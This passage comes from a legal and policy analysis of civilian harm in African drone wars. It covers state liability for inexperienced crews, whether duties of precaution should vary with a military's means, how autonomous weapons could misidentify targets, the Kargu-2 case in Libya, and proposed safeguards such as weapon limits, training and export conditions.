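An international tribunal has considered this defence in a case from the region. On 5 June 1998, early in the border war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, Eritrea sent four aircraft, one at a time, to attack the airport at Mekelle and its defences. Two of them, roughly an hour apart, dropped cluster bombs on the neighbourhood around Ayder School, about seven kilometres from the airport. Ethiopia said the bombs killed 53 people, including 12 schoolchildren, and wounded 185, including 42 schoolchildren.

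The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission ruled on the attack in its *Partial Award* (2004). Ethiopia argued that two crews would not hit the same wrong place by accident. The Commission acknowledged that such an accident was unlikely but was not convinced that the attack was deliberate. Eritrea obviously needed to use its few aircraft against Ethiopia's stronger air force, and its pilots and the people who programmed the aiming computers were "utterly inexperienced". The Commission also accepted that Eritrea had to use some of these people because it had very few others. It wrote that the law does not require precautions that are "practically impossible".

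The Commission nevertheless found "a lack of essential care". Two of the three bombing runs had come nowhere near their targets, and Eritrea had not taken appropriate action to prevent a recurrence. MyJoyOnline reported that the Commission's later ruling on damages set an amount for the harm at the school, so Eritrea had to pay despite the crews' inexperience.

This is a single ruling, and it concerned the liability of a state, not the guilt of any pilot, but it is a useful guide to how a court might treat an importing military. A poor air force may use the people it has, but it must take a basic level of care with them and learn from its mistakes. The duty to learn from mistakes would be awkward for Nigeria, because the army struck Tudun Biri in December 2023, more than ten months after the air force killed the herders at Rukubi, and the state answers for both services.

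### Blum's case for duties that follow means

Many climate and trade treaties give rich countries heavier obligations than poor ones, under the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Gabriella Blum, a Harvard law professor, asked whether the law of war should do the same. She mainly asked whether it should hold the United States to stricter rules than the Taliban, but the argument can also be used to support requiring less of weaker parties.

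Four justifications for the climate and trade rules might also apply to the law of war. Total harm may fall if each party does as much as it can. Equal rules are arguably unfair, because the same precaution takes a larger share of a poor army's budget. Powerful states have benefited from past harm and should help to repair it. And sometimes only the stronger side can help the civilians who depend on it.

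Blum thought states were unlikely to agree on rules that openly differ between armies. Courts and monitors could more plausibly read flexible words such as "feasible" and "excessive" differently for different armies. The law of war already contains one standard that varies with a state's means. Under the Third Geneva Convention, a state must house prisoners of war as well as it houses its own troops in the same area, so prisoners held by a rich state will usually be housed better than those held by a poor one.

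She also considered whether lower standards could persuade armies that now ignore the rules to make some effort. If weaker forces killed six civilians for every enemy fighter and the law allowed them four, some might try to comply. Heller (2011), in a response also titled *On a Differential Law of War*, objected that the proportionality rule compares civilian harm with the military advantage of the particular attack, not with the number of fighters killed. If four civilians per fighter were lawful, an army that found ten fighters at a market could kill 40 shoppers, whether the ten were about to attack a town or were off-duty cooks.

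Heller also doubted that judges could openly apply one rule in two ways, since they have to give reasons and treat like cases alike. He thought the duty to take precautions was better suited than proportionality to setting different standards for different states, because how far that duty extends is an objective question. He wholeheartedly supported one such duty, which would require stronger states to spend more on precise weapons.

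Blum was more hesitant. She thought that duties to buy such weapons might well reduce harm, but that the overall effect of differentiated duties could not be determined. If the stronger side must risk more of its soldiers to protect civilians, for instance, the weaker side has more reason to hide among civilians.

Neither author offers importing militaries much relief, because both measure strength against the enemy in a particular war. Burkina Faso's army is weak beside the American one, but the insurgents it fights have nothing comparable to a TB2. Heller thinks the case for asking more of the stronger side is usually better in civil wars, because the government is richer than the rebels and still has obligations to citizens who live in rebel territory. Applied consistently, the argument would mean asking more of Burkina Faso's army when it bombs a market that insurgents control.

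### The case for equal duties

Under the traditional principle of the equality of belligerents, the same rules bind every side in a war, regardless of its strength or cause, even when its enemy breaks them. Quéguiner, writing in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, argues that precautions are obligations for all belligerents, not just encouragement to good practice. A lower standard for weaker militaries would also be easy to abuse, since almost any army can point to some way in which it is weaker than its enemy.

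Strictly speaking, this principle applies between enemies in the same war. Under it, Nigeria's army cannot claim that it is held to a lower standard than the gangs it fights, but the principle does not determine whether the army must match American procedures.

A better argument for equal duties is that tying duties to means can discourage an army from improving its means. Suppose an army with no analysts carries out 100 strikes a year and misidentifies the people in 20 of them. If its duties depend on its means, it can say that it did everything feasible each time, so none of the 20 mistakes is a breach of the duty to verify. It then hires analysts, who cut the mistakes to five a year. In each of those five, the commander ignores the analysts' doubts, so all five are breaches. The army makes fewer mistakes, but its breaches have risen from none to five, so a commander who cared only about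 legal exposure would get rid of the analysts.

There is no evidence that an African army has reasoned this way, and a commander may have other reasons to want analysts, such as not wasting bombs. But outsiders do seem to hold more capable forces to a higher standard. Blum cites the finding that Amnesty International was far more critical of American air strikes in Kosovo and Iraq than of the Scud missiles that Iraq fired at Israel in 1991.

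### What stays the same for everyone

Much of the law on attacks applies regardless of a military's resources. An army short of staff still may not attack civilians, or go ahead with an attack when it expects excessive civilian harm. The table, based on the ICRC's account, compares the treaty and customary rules. The last column is an interpretation.

| Duty | Additional Protocol I | Customary law | Does it vary with means? |
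|---|---|---|---|
| Never attack civilians | Article 51(2) | Same | No |
| Never launch an attack expected to cause excessive civilian harm | Article 51(5)(b) | Same | No, though a poorer force may estimate the harm less well |
| In doubt, presume that a person is a civilian | Article 50(1) | Assess whether there are enough signs to justify an attack | No |
| Call off an attack if the target proves to be the wrong one | Article 57(2)(b) | Do everything feasible to call it off | Hardly, but somebody has to be watching |
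| Verify the target | Article 57(2)(a)(i) | Same | Yes |
| Choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm | Article 57(2)(a)(ii) | Same | Yes |

The rule on doubt matters most for a force without analysts. Such a force has fewer ways to verify a target, so it may owe fewer precautions. But it will also be in doubt more often, and when in doubt it must hold its fire. If it obeys the rule, it will carry out fewer strikes than a well-informed force would.

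Under the treaty, the duty to call off an attack begins only when the mistake "becomes apparent". If nobody was watching Tudun Biri between the two bombs, the army could say that no mistake had become apparent to it. The reply is that attackers must also take constant care to spare civilians, which a crew fails to do if it bombs a crowd and stops looking.

In civil wars, Additional Protocol II of 1977 applies instead of Additional Protocol I. Protocol II bans attacks on civilians but has no article on proportionality or precautions, so both duties rest on customary law in these wars. *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), part of the ICRC's study of customary law, concludes that the general duty to take precautions applies in both international and civil wars.

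For states outside Additional Protocol I, such as Turkey, it matters which of its rules are customary. Yves Sandoz, an editor of the ICRC's commentary on the two protocols, explains in *Commentary* that the protocols partly restate custom, which binds all states, and partly develop new law, which binds only the parties. States disagree about which rules are customary, and the Italian jurist Fausto Pocar notes that some major non-parties have serious reservations about whether some of the protocol's principles bind them. The presumption of civilian status is especially open to such objections, since its customary version is weaker. The basic duty to take precautions is more clearly customary. The Claims Commission measured the Mekelle attack against Article 57 even though Eritrea, like Turkey, was not a party to the protocol.

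### Two forces and one market

Two armies hear that an insurgent commander will be at a town's weekly market at nine in the morning. The first has had a drone over the town since five. Its analysts have earlier footage of the commander and have followed him from a known camp. The second has a phone call from one informant, who says the commander is wearing a blue robe and standing by the tyre seller. Its drone has just arrived, and the camera shows a man in blue beside a pile of tyres.

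The market is the same size as the one in the earlier calculation and has 200 people in it, so a bomb with a lethal radius of 10 metres would kill about 39. The first army has identified its target, but killing 38 bystanders to get one local commander would be excessive on almost any reading of the rule. The second army has not counted the crowd, but it can see that the place is a market, and its strike would do the same harm even if its informant is right. Neither army may attack, whether or not a military's duties depend on its means.

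The man in blue then leaves on a motorbike, and both drones follow him. Five kilometres out of town, he stops on an empty road. The expected harm to bystanders is now close to zero, so the only remaining question is who he is. Because the first army has good evidence of his identity, it may strike on either view.

The second army still has only the informant's word. If a military's duties depend on its means, this army can argue that it has used its only source and its only camera, and may act on what they show. If duties are the same for every military, one unconfirmed report is not enough, and the army has to confirm the man's identity or refrain from attacking him. Both views presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but they disagree about how much doubt an army may accept once it has no way left to reduce it.

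Suppose the second army fires and the man turns out to have been a mechanic who had gone to buy tyres. On the first view, the army made a lawful mistake, and his family has no claim under the law of war. On the second, it broke the law, and the state owes them reparation.

Before accepting the first view, a court should ask whether the second army had any other way to check. Its drone could have followed the man home, and an officer could have called somebody else in the town. The army's defence holds only if these steps were impracticable, and they rarely are for an army whose drone can stay up all day.

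The two views therefore differ mainly over strikes on isolated people whom an army has barely identified. Many of the worst African cases were different, such as those at Bouro and near Boulkessi, where the Burkinabè army bombed crowded markets. Neither view allows an army to do that, even if it is short of staff.

### Whether a state must build the capacity

No treaty article requires a state to hire image analysts, but a few impose similar duties. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to teach the law to their armed forces in peacetime as well as in war, and Additional Protocol I requires them to make legal advisers available. Both duties concern knowledge of the law rather than knowledge of the people a drone observes.

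The duty to "respect and ensure respect" for the law goes further. The ICRC reads it as obliging states to determine whether their weapons can be used lawfully and to ensure that their forces use them lawfully. A state would struggle to meet the second obligation if it bought armed drones for use over villages without any way of finding out who lives there.

According to Blum, several governments have said explicitly that the law does not oblige them to buy or develop more precise weapons. A duty to pay for analysts would probably meet the same objection. She adds that a failure to buy equipment is difficult to blame on any one person, so prosecutors could do little about it. Victims would have to bring their claims against the state. In climate agreements, rich countries often help poorer ones meet their obligations. Blum mentions a similar duty to share intelligence or targeting technology,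 but considers it less realistic in war.

The most defensible reading is that the duty depends on which strikes a state chooses to carry out. A state may do without analysts if it carries out only strikes it can judge without them, such as attacks on artillery in open country. If it wants to strike people in inhabited areas, it needs some reliable way of telling who they are. This reading also removes the incentive to stay ignorant, because hiring more analysts increases the number of targets a state can lawfully attack.

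It is unclear how long a new drone force can keep citing inexperience. Eritrea's crews were flying in the first weeks of a war, with weapons they had hardly used, but the armies of Mali and Burkina Faso have had more than three years to learn to use their TB2 drones.

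## What changes when the weapon selects the target

The crew of a remotely piloted drone judges one target at a time and can keep watching it until the missile lands. With an autonomous weapon, the last human decision may come when somebody activates it. That person must judge in advance strikes that could happen hours later and many kilometres away, against objects nobody has yet picked out.

### Judging every possible strike in advance

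The ICRC starts from the rule that people, not machines, must decide whether an attack is lawful. With an autonomous weapon, people must decide this before activating it, so the ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation. It acknowledges other views, for instance that the attack begins only when the sensor detects something. But the CCW's amended protocol on mines offers a precedent for the ICRC's position, because several of its rules apply from the moment soldiers lay a mine rather than when somebody steps on it.

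The user doesn't know what will trigger the weapon, or exactly where and when. The ICRC concludes that the user must make sure any strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for changes that are reasonably foreseeable. This affects all three central rules on attacks:

- **Distinction:** whatever sets off a strike has to be a lawful target at that moment.
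- **Proportionality:** the user has to estimate the harm to bystanders around each possible target, and also the military advantage of destroying it, which changes as the fighting moves. Strikes can count together if they serve one aim, such as disabling an air-defence network. Otherwise each needs its own justification.
- **Precautions:** the user has to know how the sensor performs at night, in bad weather and against enemy deception.

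When a weapon selects its own target, its user needs to know about a much larger area. If a missile kills within 10 metres, a crew attacking a parked truck needs to know who is inside a circle of about 314 square metres. If a munition with the same warhead searches 60 kilometres of road for trucks, the danger zone is a strip 60 kilometres long and 20 metres wide. That is roughly 1.2 square kilometres, about 3,800 times the area of the circle. The user should know where the road passes a school or a market and when those places fill up, but doesn't have to inspect every metre.

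The risk of an unlawful strike also grows with the time a weapon spends searching. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance, in any ten minutes, that something happens on the road to make a strike unlawful, such as a bus breaking down beside the target. During a missile's half-minute flight the chance is about 0.1 per cent, and the crew can still steer the missile away. Over a two-hour search it is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 per cent. The ICRC's proposed limits on area and duration would reduce this risk.

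A user who has not studied what could trigger a weapon may break the law as soon as they activate it. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon without knowing whether anything other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it. On that reading, an army that activates such a weapon in a district whose traffic it has never studied commits a violation, even if the first truck the weapon destroys is full of fighters.

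### The same pick-up at breakfast and at noon

An object is a lawful target only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank nearly always meets the first condition. A hill may meet it because of its location, a bridge because enemy troops are about to cross it, and a hotel while soldiers are sleeping there.

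A pick-up usually becomes a military objective through its use, which can change several times a day. One truck might take onions to market at seven, carry fighters at noon and drive a patient to a clinic at three, while its shape and engine heat stay the same. A drone crew that sees the fighters climb in and keeps watching knows what the truck is being used for. A target profile for pick-ups doesn't include how a particular truck has been used. The ICRC warns that a weapon meant for utility trucks used by soldiers could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

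People with far more information than a sensor also struggle to classify these vehicles. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo there, examined a shipment of more than 600 four-wheel-drive vehicles intended as "technicals", or pick-ups with mounted weapons. The vehicles themselves were ordinary, and the Panel would not normally treat civilian vehicles as a breach of the embargo. It called this shipment a technical breach because its size and destination should have raised suspicion, but accepted that the shipping company could not reasonably have known.

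Motorcycles are harder still, because farmers and traders in the Sahel ride them as well as insurgents. A moving motorcycle always has a rider, so a target profile for moving motorcycles is arguably a profile for people, and the ICRC wants to ban profiles for people outright. The ICRC has also proposed limiting targets to objects that are military objectives by nature. That would rule out profiles for ordinary motorcycles and pick-ups, but negotiators dropped the corresponding clause from the UN text in 2026.

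### How often the weapon would be right about pick-ups

In an example with invented numbers, a district has 1,000 pick-ups, 20 of them carrying fighters. A recogniser, the software that compares sensor data with the target profile, flags 90 per cent of those 20 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest.

- It correctly flags 0.9 × 20 = 18 trucks.
- It wrongly flags 0.05 × 980 = 49 trucks.
- Of the 67 trucks it flags, 18 carry fighters, or about 27 per cent.

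The result is so poor because civilian trucks outnumber the others by 49 to one, so even a small error rate produces many mistakes. If p is the share of trucks carrying fighters, c the share of those that the recogniser catches, and f the share of other trucks that it wrongly flags, then:

share of flagged trucks that carry fighters = pc ÷ (pc + (1 − p)f)

The table keeps the catch rate at 90 per cent and varies the other two numbers.

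| Trucks carrying fighters, per 1,000 | 1% of other trucks flagged | 5% flagged | 10% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% right | 8% right | 4% right |
| 20 | 65% right | 27% right | 16% right |
| 100 | 91% right | 67% right | 50% right |
| 500 | 99% right | 95% right | 90% right |

To know which figure applies, a user needs both the number of trucks carrying fighters and the recogniser's error rate. The number of trucks has to come from local intelligence and may change after every raid. The error rate can come from the manufacturer's tests, but it also depends on local habits. Where pick-ups double as buses, men often stand in the back with tools and bundles, so a recogniser could make far more mistakes there than on a test range.

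An honest manufacturer could easily mislead an importing military. If half of the trucks in a test carried people playing fighters, the manufacturer could truthfully report that 95 per cent of the trucks its recogniser flagged were flagged correctly. In the district with 20 trucks carrying fighters, the same recogniser, with the same error rate, would be right about 27 per cent of the trucks it flagged.

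Intelligence staff can raise that figure without changing the software. If they limit the search to trucks leaving a known camp, and half of those carry fighters, the recogniser is right 95 per cent of the time again.

Tanks are much easier to recognise. In a district with 20 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, if a recogniser caught 90 per cent of the tanks and mistook one civilian vehicle in 10,000 for a tank, more than 99 per cent of the vehicles it identified as tanks would be tanks. The user would still have to check who was near each one.

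The pick-up example is simplified, because a loitering munition destroys itself in a single attack and so would not hit all 67 trucks. The truck it did hit would be the wrong one about 73 per cent of the time, so ten such munitions would hit about seven wrong trucks. A better recogniser would do less harm, but to be right nine times out of ten in this district, it could wrongly flag only two of the 980 other trucks. Software may reach that standard, but a buyer would need local tests to find out.

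### What the UN experts reported about the Kargu-2

The best-known case in which an autonomous weapon may have attacked people involves the Kargu-2 in Libya. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone with four rotors that dives into its target and explodes. According to KPBS (2021), it can operate autonomously or manually, and its maker, STM, advertises machine learning and real-time image processing.

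In March 2020, Libya's Government of National Accord began an offensive against Khalifa Haftar's forces. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Panel added that these weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

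The strongest evidence in this account is that the weapon was in Libya. The Panel identified it there in May 2020 and listed its delivery as a Turkish breach of the arms embargo. How it was used is much less clear. Because the account says "or", either a Kargu-2 or a remotely piloted drone could have attacked any particular convoy. A munition that works without a data link may have selected its own target, but it may also have locked on to one that an operator had chosen before the link ended, which the ICRC does not count as autonomous targeting. STM denied that the weapon had attacked autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, though the company had an obvious interest in denying it.

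The Panel also did not state that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. Its phrase "significant casualties" refers to Russian-made Pantsir air-defence systems, although press analysis quoted in the ICRC's online casebook took it to mean losses among Haftar's forces. The Panel's sources for this part of its report included confidential military contacts, UN staff in Libya, two think-tank papers and social media, but it did not specify which supported the Kargu-2 passage. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal commentary, calls the episode a "possible use" of an autonomous weapon, which seems about right.

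The Government of National Accord in effect relied on Turkey for part of its targeting. Turkish advisers trained in NATO tactics were helping to plan the offensive, and Turkey was operating the equipment that intercepted enemy signals. So even if the Kargu-2 did select targets, the case does not show what a weak military would do with such a weapon on its own.

The Panel also lists a Harpy, the Israeli radar-seeking munition, among the deliveries to the same side. Using it would raise fewer problems than using a Kargu-2 to search for convoys, because a military radar is a military objective by nature.

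### What is known about other African wars

As of late November 2026, no investigator appears to have established that a weapon selected its own human target in an African war. Rahel Hassen of the Institute for Security Studies, a South African research organisation, writes in allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that drone deaths in Sudan, Ethiopia and Somalia "do not establish autonomous targeting".

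One might expect weapons that select their own targets to appear first in Sudan. A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that foreign-supplied combat drones and loitering munitions had extended the army's reach (Reuters, 2026). Wreckage from strikes in Blue Nile and West Kordofan matched the Yiha III, a loitering munition (Sudan Tribune, 2026), but identifying the model does not show who or what chose the target.

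Investigators sometimes cannot even agree on which model of weapon was used. Zaidan (2026), in *How Sudan Became a Laboratory for Drone Warfare, Thanks to Abu Dhabi*, reports that the drones and munitions used in the RSF's May 2025 attack on Port Sudan are still in dispute. To prove that a weapon selected its own target, investigators would probably need its log, its settings or a witness from the unit that launched it. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that there have been none.

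Both Sudanese forces have a reason to want weapons that work without a data link. If a jammer cuts the link, the crew of a remotely piloted drone can't attack, but a weapon that finds its own targets still can. The Panel found that Turkish jamming had neutralised Haftar's armed drones in Libya. In Sudan, Zaidan describes both forces quickly replacing their drones and air defences as each learns to counter the other's. According to allAfrica, drones caused more than 80 per cent of at least 1,390 civilian deaths in Sudan's war in the first half of 2026, so a shift towards autonomous target selection could affect many people.

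### Could a machine do better than a badly informed crew?

Human crews have killed so many civilians in African drone strikes that it is reasonable to ask whether machines would do better. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known case for them in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He compared robots with soldiers as they actually behave. A robot does not have to protect itself, he argued, so it can hold fire until the evidence is good. It has no fear or desire for revenge, and its designers can make it less likely than stressed people to ignore facts that contradict a first impression.

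Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. Fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants deserved to be treated with dignity and respect, and about one in ten reported mistreating them. He wanted robots for narrow missions alongside soldiers, and later supported a moratorium on them until they could meet a high enough standard.

The United States made a more recent version of the argument at the UN talks in 2018, saying that automated target identification could make attacks more accurate and that forces could wait longer before firing if machines faced the danger instead of soldiers. Larry Lewis, the former US adviser on civilian harm, argued in a study that year that a human decision to fire is no guarantee against mistakes, since humans made the decisions in the strikes he had examined. The mistaken US strike in Kabul in 2021 fits this argument well.

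The pick-up example also gives the argument some support. The recogniser is right only 27 per cent of the time, but a crew that fires on unchecked tips is right only 20 per cent of the time if four out of five tips are false. Tighter limits would make the recogniser more accurate. If five of the 20 trucks have mounted machine guns, a profile for those guns might catch four or five of them and wrongly hit about one other truck, so it would be right roughly four times out of five.

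But this safer weapon would ignore the 15 trucks that carry fighters but no mounted gun. An army whose enemies travel mainly in ordinary vehicles would gain little from it, and a commander under pressure for results would want a broader target profile. The ICRC already sees a trend towards looser limits on where armed forces use autonomous weapons and what they target. Arkin's argument is most convincing for narrow profiles, which are also the least useful against the insurgents that most African drone forces are fighting.

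Nobody seems to have published field data that would settle the matter. Software in 2026 interprets images far better than it did when Arkin wrote, so objections based on poor machine vision are losing force. But better vision would not have explained why people had gathered at Tudun Biri. Shabibi's discouraging findings on early US military AI in Somalia are only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons, because that AI assisted human staff.

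The African strikes can at least suggest which human failures would remain. A wrong grid reference, like the one soldiers described at Tudun Biri, could put an autonomous weapon's search area over the wrong village. A weapon with a target profile for tanks would have ignored the worshippers, but one with a profile for groups of men at night might have selected them. Someone could have stopped a second attack after seeing the results of the first only if they were watching and had a working link to the weapon.

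Anger can still affect the decisions that people make when they use these weapons. A commander who wants to punish a community can draw the search area around it and choose a target profile that fits its vehicles. Human crews sometimes commit atrocities, but a crew member can refuse an order or later testify about it. A faulty profile can also cause the same mistake in every munition that uses it until somebody investigates, and many importing militaries investigate poorly.

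These weapons may also fail to recognise surrender or injury. The ICRC, citing the philosopher Robert Sparrow, points out that a soldier putting down a rifle and raising his hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder the rifle and fire. A wounded fighter may lie still or wave incoherently. An army that attacked people with many weapons that could not detect surrender or injury might violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors. Surrendering to a remotely piloted drone is also hard, but its crew can at least interpret an unexpected gesture and wait.

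Arkin's comparison is also incomplete as a legal argument. A military does not have to choose between a machine and an uninformed crew if it could give the crew better information. If the ICRC is right that those who choose an autonomous weapon must still take feasible precautions, an army could not justify that choice by pointing to crew mistakes that a telephone call would have prevented.

Much of the benefit Arkin describes, however, does not require the machine to select the target. Software could count the people in a drone's video and block the crew from firing into a crowd. It could also flag trucks for staff to check. If the staff rejected four-fifths of the 49 wrong trucks and kept nine-tenths of the 18 right ones, about 16 right and 10 wrong would remain, raising the share of correct targets from 27 to 62 per cent. That is still far too low to justify attacking every remaining truck,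 but the staff could investigate each one further before anyone fired.

A person cannot check the target when jamming has cut the link to the weapon or an incoming missile leaves no time. In those situations, the case for letting the weapon select its target is strongest when the target is the incoming missile, or a radar or tank away from civilians.

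## Proposals for safeguards where targeting staff are lacking

When an army checks its targets badly, governments could protect civilians by limiting what its weapons attack and for how long, helping it build its staff, or making sellers attach conditions to drone sales. These measures differ greatly in how many trained people the army needs for each measure to do any good. The estimates in the table are inferred from the jobs in a well-staffed force.

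| Remedy | Trained people the army needs | Who else has to act |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomous attacks on people | Hardly any | The maker |
| Military objectives by nature only | Somebody to check what is near each possible target | The maker, and whoever tests the sensor |
| Fixed time, with self-deactivation | Hardly any | The maker |
| Fixed area | Somebody who knows the area | The maker |
| Only where there are no civilians | Enough to watch the place for weeks, or guards to keep people out | Nobody |
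| Training and new procedures | Recruits, instructors and officers who stay in the job | Foreign trainers, and a government that keeps paying salaries |
| Conditions on exports | Few, unless the seller makes staff a condition | Licensing officials and monitors in the seller's country |

### Limits on the weapon

A ban on autonomous attacks on people requires no image analysts. Restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature takes only a little more work. Someone has to test whether the sensor ignores buses and tractors, but only once for each version of the software.

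A time limit reduces the danger even if nobody in the army understands the limit. In the earlier example, a road search carried a 2 per cent risk in every ten minutes, or about 22 per cent over two hours. If the maker caps the search at 30 minutes, the risk falls to 1 − 0.98³, or about 6 per cent. But launching four such weapons in a row brings the total risk back to about 22 per cent, unless somebody looks at the road between launches.

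The CCW's amended protocol on mines shows how to write a limit that a buyer can rely on without being an expert. When aircraft or artillery scatter anti-personnel mines, no more than 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. The manufacturer has to meet those figures, and an outside laboratory can check them.

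Nobody has agreed on comparable figures for autonomous weapons. Maat for Peace, an Egyptian human rights group, asked in September 2026 for precise limits on time, area and type of target, according to a United Nations transcript. The talks have been moving away from such limits. States had already dropped the restriction to military objects, and after the final report was adopted, Norway and France both listed limits on changes to a weapon's mission parameters among its omissions. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) adds that the report no longer mentions reliability or traceability. An army needs both if it has no test engineers or investigators, because it cannot easily find a fault by itself.

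### "Only where there are no civilians"

The ICRC also suggests using autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians. This limit probably takes more intelligence work than any other on the list.

An empty screen shows only that nobody is visible at that moment. If civilians visited a stretch of bush on 5 per cent of days, a drone watching it continuously would have a 0.95ⁿ chance of seeing none in n days, and that chance would take 59 days to fall below 5 per cent. Ruling out visits on 1 per cent of days with the same confidence would take 299 days. Both figures assume that one day is much like another and that the camera misses nobody. Herders in the Sahel move with the rains, so two empty months in the dry season are weak evidence about the wet season. Asking people who graze animals nearby would be much quicker, but that is also intelligence work.

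In some places a force can keep civilians out instead of having to find out whether any are there. It can fence an air base or warn ships away from a stretch of sea, relying on guards and patrols rather than analysts. There are few such places in a war fought among villages. In June 2022 Burkina Faso's government declared two large military zones and told the residents to leave. Some people will stay after such an order because they are too old, too poor or too frightened to go, and they keep their civilian status.

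### A crowd rule for human crews

These proposals do not cover crews of remotely piloted drones, but those crews could also work under simple limits. For example, an army could forbid a crew to fire if more than ten people are visible near the target, unless an officer who did not help propose the strike has confirmed who those people are. The table applies this hypothetical rule to six strikes described earlier.

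| Strike | What the crew could probably see | Would the rule have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| Rukubi, January 2023 | Many men around a vehicle | Yes |
| Bouro, August 2023 | Dozens of people and animals at a market | Yes |
| Bidi, September 2023 | A few men, with the mourners hidden under a tent | Probably not |
| Near Boulkessi, November 2023 | Hundreds of people at a market | Yes |
| Tudun Biri, December 2023 | A floodlit crowd | Yes |
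| Dedebit, January 2022 | Shelters at night, with the people under plastic sheeting | Probably not |

An army could also ban hitting the same place again within two hours. That ban would have applied to the later bombs at Tudun Biri and Jaffey farm.

Both rules have military drawbacks. Insurgents also gather in large groups, often just before they attack a base, and an army would want an exception for people who are already shooting at its troops. The officer who confirms the target may be wrong or may sign without checking. Nor would the rule stop commanders who want to hit the market. Still, a breach would be easy to prove, because anyone with the video could count the people on the screen. A superior or a court would not first have to decide whether they were bandits.

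### What Nigeria bought from the United States

Building up the targeting staff addresses the weakness more directly. The best-documented attempt in Africa is a set of American programmes attached to aircraft sales to Nigeria.

The first sale was of 12 A-29 Super Tucanos, light propeller-driven attack aircraft. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency, the Pentagon office that handles foreign arms sales, estimated the package at $593 million in its notice *Government of Nigeria* (2017), which DefenceTalk reproduces. The notice provided for special training on the law of armed conflict and human rights, and for "air-to-ground integration to minimize civilian harm". Air-to-ground integration means the procedures by which troops tell an aircrew where a target is and the crew confirms that it is looking at the same thing. The sale came to about $500 million, including $38 million of building work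 at an air base, according to the U.S. Army's *U.S. and Nigerian officials join to celebrate $38 million*. US Africa Command's announcement, *U.S.-made A-29 Super Tucano aircraft inducted into Nigerian Air Force*, adds precision targeting to the list of training. None of these sources gives a separate cost for the training.

In April 2022 the State Department cleared the next sale to Nigeria, of 12 AH-1Z attack helicopters, apparently after members of Congress had lifted human rights objections, according to Air Force Times' *US State Dept approves $1 billion sale to Nigeria* (2022). The package includes $25 million for what Air Force Times describes as human rights-related training. The Department of Defense's *Arms Sales Notification* (2024) describes it more specifically as "institutional and technical assistance" to continue the air-to-ground programme, which includes developing targeting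 processes that comply with international humanitarian law. Help with developing these processes is close to what an importing military lacks.

The sum is about 2.5 per cent of the $997 million total, which also covers 2,000 kits for turning unguided rockets into guided ones. The notice gives the source of funds as "National Funds", so Nigeria pays for the assistance as well as the helicopters. US officials and contractors were to visit Nigeria for training and maintenance over five years, and about three contractors were to live there for two years. After that, the procedures will work only if Nigeria keeps paying people to apply them. Jennings (2024) reported for the defence publisher Janes in January 2024 that the Pentagon had confirmed the sale.

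Both programmes came with crewed aircraft, whereas Nigeria's army bought its TB2s from Turkey. AFRICOM said the joint structure for air-to-ground integration also supports army and navy operations, but it is unclear whether any army drone crew took part. Air-to-ground integration is meant to catch mistakes like the wrong grid reference that soldiers described at Tudun Biri. That strike came more than two years after the A-29s entered service, which suggests that training tied to one aircraft may not reach the unit that flies another. It does not show that the training failed, since the people involved may never have received any.

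In August 2025, Washington approved a further sale to Nigeria of bombs, rockets and ammunition worth up to $346 million. Lionel (2025), in *US approves $346 million munition sale to Nigeria*, argues that precision weapons reduce unintended harm, but says that their long-term effect will depend on training and maintenance. Greater precision does not prevent such harm when the wrong target has been chosen.

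### Whether training reduces harm

Neither government appears to have published an evaluation of whether civilian deaths fell. Mistaken strikes continued, but a list of them is not a fair test without the total number of strikes. If an air force went from 100 to 200 strikes a year and civilian deaths rose from 100 to 120, deaths per strike would fall by 40 per cent. Nigeria does not publish strike and casualty figures in a form that allows this comparison.

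Experience elsewhere is not encouraging. In 2017 the United States agreed a training programme worth about $750 million with Saudi Arabia, partly on avoiding civilian casualties. In August 2018 a Saudi-led coalition aircraft bombed a bus in Dahyan, in northern Yemen, and killed about 40 children. US government auditors reported in 2022 that the Pentagon and the State Department had not fully determined how much US support had contributed to civilian harm in Yemen.

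The European Union began training Malian soldiers in 2013, including in the law of armed conflict. In March 2022, Malian troops and foreign fighters killed at least 500 people in the town of Moura, according to UN investigators. The EU suspended its training of army units the next month. The soldiers at Moura killed many of their victims at close range, so better targeting procedures would not have saved those victims.

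The African Union's former mission in Somalia tried a more modest measure, a small cell to track reports of civilian casualties. A force with few staff could reasonably start with one, because without such a record nobody can tell whether a new rule or training course has made any difference.

### What sellers ask of buyers

Export conditions move much of the checking to the seller. The main international standard is the Arms Trade Treaty, which has been in force since 2014 and covers combat aircraft and the bombs they drop. Article 6 forbids a state to authorise a sale if it knows that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, including attacks directed against civilians. In other cases, Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess whether the buyer could use the arms to commit a serious violation of humanitarian or human rights law. The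 state must also consider ways to lower the risk, such as a programme agreed with the buyer's country, and refuse the sale if an "overriding" risk remains.

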